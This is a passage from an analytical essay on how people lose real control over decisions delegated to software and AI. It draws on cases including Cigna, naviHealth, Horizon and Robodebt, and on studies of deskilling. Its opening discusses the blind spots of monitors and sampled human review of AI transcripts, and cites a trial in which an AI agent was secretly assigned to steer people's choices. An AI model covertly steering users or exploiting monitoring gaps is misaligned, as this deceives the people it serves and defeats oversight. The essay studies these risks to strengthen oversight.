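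Reviewing a low share of cases need not be a problem either. Tax authorities audit only a small fraction of returns and choose many of them because something looks suspicious. In a random sample, the number of cases matters more than the share. If reviewers picked 50 transcripts at random each week and found nothing wrong in the first week, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 6 per cent of all transcripts had a problem. If they still found nothing after a year, that limit would fall to about 0.1 per cent. But 0.1 per cent of 50 million transcripts a week is still 50,000, so random sampling on this scale can detect common problems but not rare ones.

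Choosing cases by risk works better for rare problems if the monitors are good. Suppose 1,000 of the 50 million transcripts show serious misbehaviour, and the monitors flag 900 of them along with 99,100 harmless ones. Reviewers who picked 50 flags at random would probably see none of the serious cases. If another automated filter ranked the flags well, all 50 that they reviewed might be serious. Either way, the reviewers would never see the 100 serious cases the monitors missed, and would have no way to know they existed.

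So 50 reviews a week could be enough only if the company knew how often its monitors and filters fail. It could find out by having people review a random sample of unflagged transcripts, and by planting known faults to see whether anyone catches them. American airport security uses the second method, projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has planted faults to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate either its human review or the AI summaries reviewers rely on.

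Planted faults would also help answer the question the developer study leaves open. If an insurer hid 20 bad drafts among a handler's claims over a month, catching 12 would show that her review still affected outcomes, while catching only one would show that it was nominal, however many hours she spent on it. People who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many faults they normally catch.

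Even the decisions people still make may not be their own. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the same option anyway. But the trial does show why the number of decisions people sign off is a poor measure of who controls them.

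### Reviews that last seconds

Human review can become a formality even without advanced AI. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a case at the American health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's computer system checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If a claim didn't match, the system sent it to a company doctor to reject. According to ProPublica, doctors signed off these denials in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

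Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that because the review took place after treatment, it didn't deny any patient care. But a patient whose claim Cigna rejects may still have to pay the bill. If the list of accepted treatments was accurate, most denials may have been right. However, a doctor who spends about a second on a claim can't tell whether the patient is an exception, so whoever wrote the list in effect made the decision.

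In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported a case with much higher stakes. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them about Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said that he had "zero added value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval.

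The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack complied with international law and the military's own rules. The public can't settle the dispute from the officers' testimony and the military's statement. If the officers are right, analysts were required to examine each target independently, but the way reviews were done made this impossible. In both cases, the people harmed by mistakes had no say in how long the review took.

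### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human reviewer may take the blame when an automated system fails. The reviewer had little control over what happened but is the easiest person to hold responsible. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the reviewer protects the technology and the company behind it.

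One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions and made serious mistakes. She argues that public accounts focused on those mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left the pilots poorly prepared to take over.

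In 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

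She was partly to blame, because she could have put the phone away. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself correctly, and decades of research had shown that people do this badly. An accurate account has to include both her choice and Uber's. The same applies to a handler who signs a wrong refusal. The handler could have opened the photographs for that claim, but not for all sixty claims that day.

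Companies can't always avoid liability by blaming an employee, since a customer can usually sue the insurer no matter who signed the refusal letter. But when an insurer can treat a bad refusal as one handler's carelessness, it bears less of the loss. Besides being unfair to the handler, this gives the insurer less reason to pay for a check that works and a reason to keep requiring the handler's signature.

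## What it costs to refuse or overrule an automated decision

Even a handler who barely reads her drafts will notice some of the bad ones, and customers will notice when the insurer wrongly refuses to pay them. If they all objected, the insurer would soon learn where its software fails. The fourth premise is that objecting is too burdensome for them.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Employees who overrule a machine and customers who appeal its decisions are using voice, while a customer who changes insurers is using exit. A worker who keeps her job but refuses to use the software is doing a little of both.

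| Form of dissent | In the insurance office | What makes it costly |
|---|---|---|
| An employee overrules the machine | A handler rejects a draft | She needs time to justify it and takes the blame if she is wrong |
| A worker refuses to use it | A handler decides claims from the bare file | She misses her target and may lose her job |
| An affected person appeals | A customer disputes a refusal | She has to prove her case without knowing how the software reached its answer |
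| A customer or citizen leaves | A customer changes insurers | Other insurers may use the same software, and a citizen has only one tax authority |

When dissatisfied people leave, an organization can face less pressure to improve. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service even though shippers could use trucks instead. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railways lost their most determined critics, and public money covered the lost revenue. Similarly, if the most conscientious handler resigns in protest, the insurer loses the person most likely to reject a bad draft.

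### Who takes the blame

A handler who signs a bad draft shares the fault with the company that made the software, the manager who bought it, and colleagues who would have signed it too. If she rejects a good draft, the mistake is hers alone. She therefore has a reason to sign even when she expects to be right. Looking only at her own interests, she will overrule a draft when

*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *b* + *c*

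Here *p* is the probability that the draft is wrong, *s* is what she loses by signing a wrong draft, *b* is what she loses by rejecting a good one, and *c* is what she loses by writing the justification.

Suppose an insurance employee reviews decisions drafted by software. She loses $100 of her bonus for signing a wrong draft and $500 for rejecting a good one, and she would pay $20 to avoid writing the justification that a rejection requires. If she is 80 per cent sure that a draft is wrong, signing it costs her an average of $80 and rejecting it costs her an average of $120, so she signs. If either mistake costs the insurer and customer $10,000 between them, they lose an average of $8,000 when she signs, compared with $2,000 if she rejects the draft. She overrules the software only when she is at least about 87 per cent sure that it is wrong. If she lost $500 for either mistake, she would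 overrule it when she was more than 52 per cent sure.

The office also logs every draft she rejects, but many of the wrong drafts she signs are never discovered. If only one in five is discovered, *s* falls to $20 on average, and she gains nothing by rejecting a draft even when she is certain it is wrong.

Mock jurors showed a similar asymmetry. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. The share was 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the system had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. The experiment didn't cover radiologists who followed a false alarm, so it shows the asymmetry only for missed diagnoses.

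The asymmetry depends on how an organisation assigns blame. A handler who expected to be blamed for the software's mistakes, which Elish calls being in a "moral crumple zone", would have more reason to overrule it if she had time to find those mistakes.

### The one per cent target at naviHealth

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, manages nursing-home care for patients leaving hospital. Its clients are Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that the US government funds for older and disabled people. A program called nH Predict compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how long she will need to stay.

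Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping their patients' combined stays within 3 per cent of these estimates in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023. One case manager had 27 patients, and sometimes as many as 40. If the program predicted 17 days for each of the 27, the 1 per cent target would allow fewer than five extra days in total, unless some patients left early. A single patient with pneumonia could use up all of them.

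Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the length-of-stay target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. naviHealth fired one of them, Amber Lynch, in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay. It also cited late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case doesn't show what would have happened if she had missed only the length-of-stay target.

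Asking for more time also often failed. In 2021, staff complained that naviHealth's doctors had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, even though staff had clearly marked those patients as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Staff had less reason to take a personal risk by objecting if nobody would read their objection.

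UnitedHealth says it does not use the program or its targets to deny care. It told STAT that the 1 per cent target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators can approve a longer stay but only its doctors can deny one, and that the doctors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. If this is accurate, coordinators had formal authority to approve a longer stay than the program predicted, and the dispute is about what they risked by using that authority.

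Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and no court has yet ruled on whether their allegations are true. A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators since November 2017. These records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the predictions. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December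 2027.

### Why few patients appeal

Patients can appeal against a denial, but they need time and money. The nH Predict algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Ross and Herman report that a federal judge ruled in her favour more than a year later, after she had spent her life savings on care. Gloria Bent won two appeals over her husband's care after brain surgery. A third denial arrived a few days after her second win, and she lost her appeal against it.

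*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed against 18 per cent of denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. Of every 100 denials, the insurers reversed about 17 and nobody contested 82. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so mistakes may be less common among the 82. But if even half of the 82 were wrong, there were more than twice as many unchallenged wrong denials as reversed ones.

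The insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. This figure doesn't measure nH Predict's accuracy, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for admission requests in May 2023. The program's widely repeated "90 per cent error rate" doesn't measure its accuracy either. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, that figure comes from the families' complaint and refers to denials that patients appealed. The complaint puts those patients at about 0.2 per cent of the total.

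Appeals are also rare for other kinds of care that need an insurer's approval. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients appealed against 11.5 per cent of denials that year, and that 80.7 per cent of appeals succeeded at least in part.

Leaving UnitedHealth may not help a patient avoid the program either, because naviHealth also works for Humana, another large insurer, and for many regional plans. Ross and Herman estimate that naviHealth's practices could affect half of the people in Medicare Advantage.

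### Horizon

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed people called subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and Horizon showed shortfalls in many of their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

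A subpostmaster had to declare her accounts at the end of each trading period to keep the branch open. She could settle a shortfall on the Horizon screen, but to dispute one she had to ring a helpline. The Post Office insisted that her contract made her liable for losses she couldn't explain, and staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have revealed a fault in the software.

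Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, repeatedly rang the helpline about shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. The judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. This presumption saves time when nobody has a real reason to doubt the computer. But a subpostmaster facing prosecution could seldom find evidence against Horizon without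 records she had no power to search.

In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The 555 subpostmasters who brought the case settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. In July the public inquiry into the scandal reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of it.

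### Robodebt

In Australia, the Robodebt scheme required welfare recipients to disprove debts that software had calculated. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the software divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

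In an invented example, a woman has no work for the first half of the year and claims benefits, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. The software averages her income over the year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then calculates that she must repay some of her benefits, although she reported her income correctly.

Until Robodebt, staff often asked employers for records before claiming a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to find payslips or bank statements that could be several years old. If they didn't respond, the government could treat the calculated debt as real, send debt collectors and take the money from their tax refunds. Someone with a small debt might lose less by paying than by tracking down a former employer.

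Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, who heard such appeals at a tribunal, ruled that average income alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge his ruling in a higher court, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The person who had appealed no longer had to pay, but other recipients continued to receive the same kind of demand.

The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. A settlement in 2021 provided refunds and A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

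Neither Horizon nor Robodebt used AI. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt's central mistake was a division by 26. Disputing their output was hard because the organisation treated it as correct and made the person disputing it prove it wrong. An AI system could make this harder still, since a recipient can check a division on paper but not a prediction based on millions of earlier cases.

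### Employers that require AI

A worker who doesn't trust a machine may prefer not to use it at all. Several large employers made this harder in 2025 and 2026. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff in April 2025 that he expected everyone to use AI and that their use of it would count in performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. A senior manager at Microsoft told colleagues that using AI was "no longer optional", and Meta said that from 2026 it would assess employees on their results with AI. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the consultancy Accenture had begun to track how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools, and would consider this in promotions.

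Some employers have fired people who declined to use AI. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had given engineers about a week to sign up for AI programming tools. He then called a Saturday meeting with those who hadn't, and fired the ones who had no good reason for not signing up. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, said he had replaced nearly 80 per cent of his staff within about a year, largely because they resisted AI. Both men were describing their own decisions and may have wanted to sound tough. Their accounts show that people can lose their jobs for refusing, but not how often this happens.

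These rules require people to use AI but don't require them to accept its output. A Coinbase engineer could sign up for the tool and reject every suggestion. She would be less free to do this if her employer also expected her to produce twice as much, as the software company in He and colleagues' study did. An opinion article in Fair Observer argues that whenever work gets faster, managers make the higher output the normal workload. If so, refusing would become harder even without a formal rule, but the article has no data on workers who refused.

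Using AI can also hurt a worker's reputation. In a study reported in 2025, Oguz Acar and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of code. Engineers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower. Workers may therefore avoid AI to protect their reputations, and employers may need mandates partly to overcome this reluctance.

### Where pressure becomes coercion

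Coercion involves a threat, and several of these consequences were threats. The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress in Hampshire, with theft over a shortfall of about £36,000. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, and she repaid money she had never taken. She gave way because she feared prison, so she was coerced on any of the accounts described earlier. The Australian government's demands were also coercive, because it could take the money by force of law.

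A threat of dismissal is harder to classify. An engineer who normally expects to keep her job is worse off if her employer tells her to use AI or leave, but the employer could reply that it has only changed its terms, like Frankfurt's merchant who raises his prices. That reply is weaker if naviHealth punished employees for requesting care that patients had a legal right to, as its former staff allege. An employer may set the terms of a job, but it has no right to make employees deny patients care that the law guarantees.

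These cases therefore support the fourth premise better than they support the whole argument, which says that people lose control without anyone forcing them. The Post Office and the Australian government were not trying to keep up with rivals who had automated. UnitedHealth has competitors, but it is the largest insurer in its market, and nothing in STAT's reporting suggests it would have failed without the 1 per cent target. An insurer that had to cut costs to survive would be a clearer example of economic pressure, though its managers might still pass that pressure on as a threat by disciplining handlers who miss their targets.

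### When people overrule machines

People overrule algorithms quite often when it is easy to do so. Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County noticed that some of their screening tool's scores were wrong, and they disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found in 2022 that the disparity in investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9 per cent when workers made the decisions, and would have been 20 per cent if the county had followed the tool alone.

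Judges have departed from risk scores even more. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges either to release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail or to give a reason for not doing so. Megan Stevenson calculated in 2018 that judges would have released 90 per cent of defendants without money bail if they had followed the recommendations. They released only 29 per cent that way at the first bail decision.

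A Kentucky judge has no manager who sets her a daily target, and to overrule the score she needs only to give a reason. Fear of blame may even have encouraged her to overrule it. If she releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the newspapers may report it, but few people will hear about a harmless defendant who stays in jail. Fear of blame therefore favours whichever mistake is harder to see, which isn't always following the machine.

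Overruling a machine can also make decisions worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in an American city and found that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The rest did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. An employer that removed whatever discourages staff from overruling a machine would therefore get more bad overrides as well as more good ones.

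Laboratory studies suggest that many people are willing to reject an algorithm's judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people instead gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants in such experiments risk a small bonus at most, so their choices show what people prefer when they have little to lose by refusing. The fourth premise is about what people do when refusing puts much more at risk.

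People can sometimes object as a group when objecting alone would ruin them. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Its members had to strike for 148 days, but they shared the cost, and no studio could replace them all.

Teachers in Houston also acted together, suing their school district over software that rated them by their pupils' test scores. The software's maker kept its methods secret, so a teacher couldn't check whether her own score was right. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to argue that this denied them a fair process. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

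Automated decisions are also easier to challenge when the people affected can find each other. After the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams in 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. Students received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. They protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within four days. Subpostmasters, by contrast, worked alone in separate branches, and many believed the Post Office when it told them that nobody else had a problem. Alan Bates, who led 555 of them in court, lost his branch in 2003 after disputing Horizon's figures. The High Court found the software at fault sixteen years later.

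## How separate delegations add up, and whether they can be reversed

Post Office branches in Britain were still using Horizon in 2025, more than five years after the High Court found it faulty, because the project to replace it ran late and far over budget. An organisation can know that a system has done serious harm, want to replace it, and still depend on it for years. The fifth premise is that delegations accumulate in ways that make such dependence more likely. Each one looks harmless at the time, but people gradually lose the skills and procedures they would need to take the decisions back.

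### Counting who can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux propose a way to measure how a series of small handovers changes a group's control over its decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into one decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement settles the outcome, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-seat committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

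Suppose an insurer has a five-person committee that settles large claims, and it replaces the members with AI systems one at a time. The last three columns show the number of minimal coalitions of each kind.

| Human members | AI members | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
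| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a five-person committee that decides by majority vote, any of ten groups of three people can pass a decision. If AI systems replace the members one at a time, the first replacement removes six of those groups, although four of the five members are still human. The third removes only one, but after that people can't pass anything without an AI system's vote, and the three AI systems can pass anything without a human vote. The manager who approves the third replacement has the same choice as before, between a person and a cheaper system.

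Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose collective agency. Two of them are disenfranchisement, in which people lose their place in the decision, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain a place. The committee above combines these two, but each can also happen separately. If the insurer abolished two of the five seats, any two of the remaining three people could decide, which leaves three minimal coalitions, and no AI system would have a vote. If it instead kept all five people and added two AI members, a majority would need four votes, and only 5 of the 35 minimal coalitions would be all human. If it added five AI members, a majority would need six votes, so the people could no longer win alone even though they had all kept their seats.

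The remaining route is agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but shapes which options reach the people who do. In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, since people don't know about the options they never see. Social choice theory also shows that controlling the order of votes can be enough to determine the result, even when people see every option and cast every vote. Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins if everyone votes according to their ranking.

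To track these changes, Moon and Boudreaux suggest measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the table, the size of a minimal coalition stays at three from the first row to the last, so only the membership shows the change. Agenda control can leave all three measures unchanged unless someone counts the system that picks the options as part of the deciding group.

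The model has a formal end state, in which one minimal coalition decides everything. This is not quite the same as people losing control. Five independent AI members under majority rule still form ten minimal coalitions, so they have not reached the end state, although no human has a vote. A firm whose human founder decides everything has reached it. The end state therefore describes how concentrated power is, and the membership of the coalition shows whether people or machines hold it. (Five copies of one AI model that always voted together would in practice count as a single member.)

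Counting votes also doesn't show who actually makes the decisions. If all five people on the committee sign whatever the software recommends, the count is still ten all-human coalitions. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override a system, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. These measures would reveal more about such a committee. The count doesn't show how hard it would be to reverse the delegation either. To go back, the insurer in the last row would have to find five people who know how to judge a large claim.

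Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from the end state. AI systems that held power would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI systems from so many processes would be expensive and complicated. Lost skills and the cost of removal can become obstacles long before AI systems hold any power of their own.

### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also take over when the automation fails. An operator who only watches loses the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run the process by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. She drew on research in industrial control rooms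 rather than her own experiments, so the paper gives a reason to expect skills to fade but doesn't measure how quickly they do.

Some skills last longer without practice than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do when an instrument failed. If judgement fades before manual skill, claims handlers are especially vulnerable, because their job is mostly judgement.

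The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious tissue on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

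A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. They may also have used the AI for different kinds of patients than those they examined without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this study among others and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses are.

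*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Adjusting for differences between patients removed nearly all of the gap between the before and after figures. The experienced doctors' rates over the same three periods were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

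This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one, and because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Learning with AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better on later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

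Patients could gain from AI even if their doctors' own skills fade. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A hospital that always uses the AI may therefore find more adenomas than before. It would notice the lost skill only when the AI failed or the hospital wanted to stop using it.

### Skills that people never learn

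People who start work after the handover may never build the skill that earlier workers had. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with 52 programmers who had to complete two short tasks using Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill reviewers need. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

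The programmers learned different amounts depending on how they used the assistant. Four who had it write everything finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so stronger ones may have been more likely to ask about concepts. But if the pattern is real, a tight deadline would push people towards the faster approach, which teaches them less.

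The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show what the programmers remembered a month later or whether they would have caught up with practice. The assistant was also much weaker than current AI agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users no longer have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

Other experiments suggest that AI can help or harm learning, depending on how much of the thinking it does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable harm to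 exam results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a test than those who did not, and a smaller advantage remained a week later.

Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim about the whole population in either direction. AI companies can see what millions of users do with their products, but not what those users can do alone. An organisation that looks only at its current output can't see what its staff could do alone either. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles solved 3.42 a minute once the help was removed, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. The people who asked may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with, but an employer who judged them by their speed with AI would still have overestimated their speed without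 it.

### The missing junior loop

Beginners usually learn a trade by doing its routine work under supervision, and some later become the experts who check other people's work. Routine work is also the easiest to automate. A firm that automates it saves beginners' wages now but has fewer experts later, which Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop." In their model, a check costs twice as much if the checker has half the experience. Automation can thus make the remaining human checks too expensive even if the machines' work does not change.

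A hypothetical insurer has 100 experienced claims handlers. Each year 5 per cent of them leave, and a new handler takes five years to train. If the insurer hires nobody for ten years, it has 60 left. If it then starts to recruit, only 46 of the original handlers remain when the first trainees are ready, and those 46 have had to teach them. More money would bring in more trainees but would not shorten the training much. The insurer could instead hire trained handlers from its rivals, unless they had stopped training people too. Each firm has some reason to leave training to the others, because a handler it trains can move to a competitor.

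There is some evidence that firms have begun to hire fewer beginners. In 2025, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger examined records from about 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to those that did not, mostly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The fall in junior technical hires at Anthropic fits this pattern.

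But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement of workers, and firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which hurt young programmers whether or not AI could do their work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that AI chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Some employers are also trying to maintain their supply of experienced staff. IBM said in early 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, partly because it would otherwise run short.

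If firms hire fewer juniors, those they do hire could also learn faster. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-service workers who received suggested replies from an AI system. When the system broke down, workers who had used it still performed better than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. But they had still been handling every customer themselves, unlike a beginner whose whole task has been automated.

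The loss could spread beyond single firms. Researchers at MIT have modelled a community whose shared knowledge depends on individuals' efforts to learn. Accurate AI advice gives each person less reason to learn, and shared knowledge can reach a tipping point. In their model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off.

### What it costs to switch back

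Switching costs are the one-off costs of changing to another supplier or way of working. To return to human decisions, the insurer would have to recruit and train handlers, convert its records into a form they can read, end or buy out its software contract, and probably run both systems together for a while. These costs tend to grow as more of the business relies on the software.

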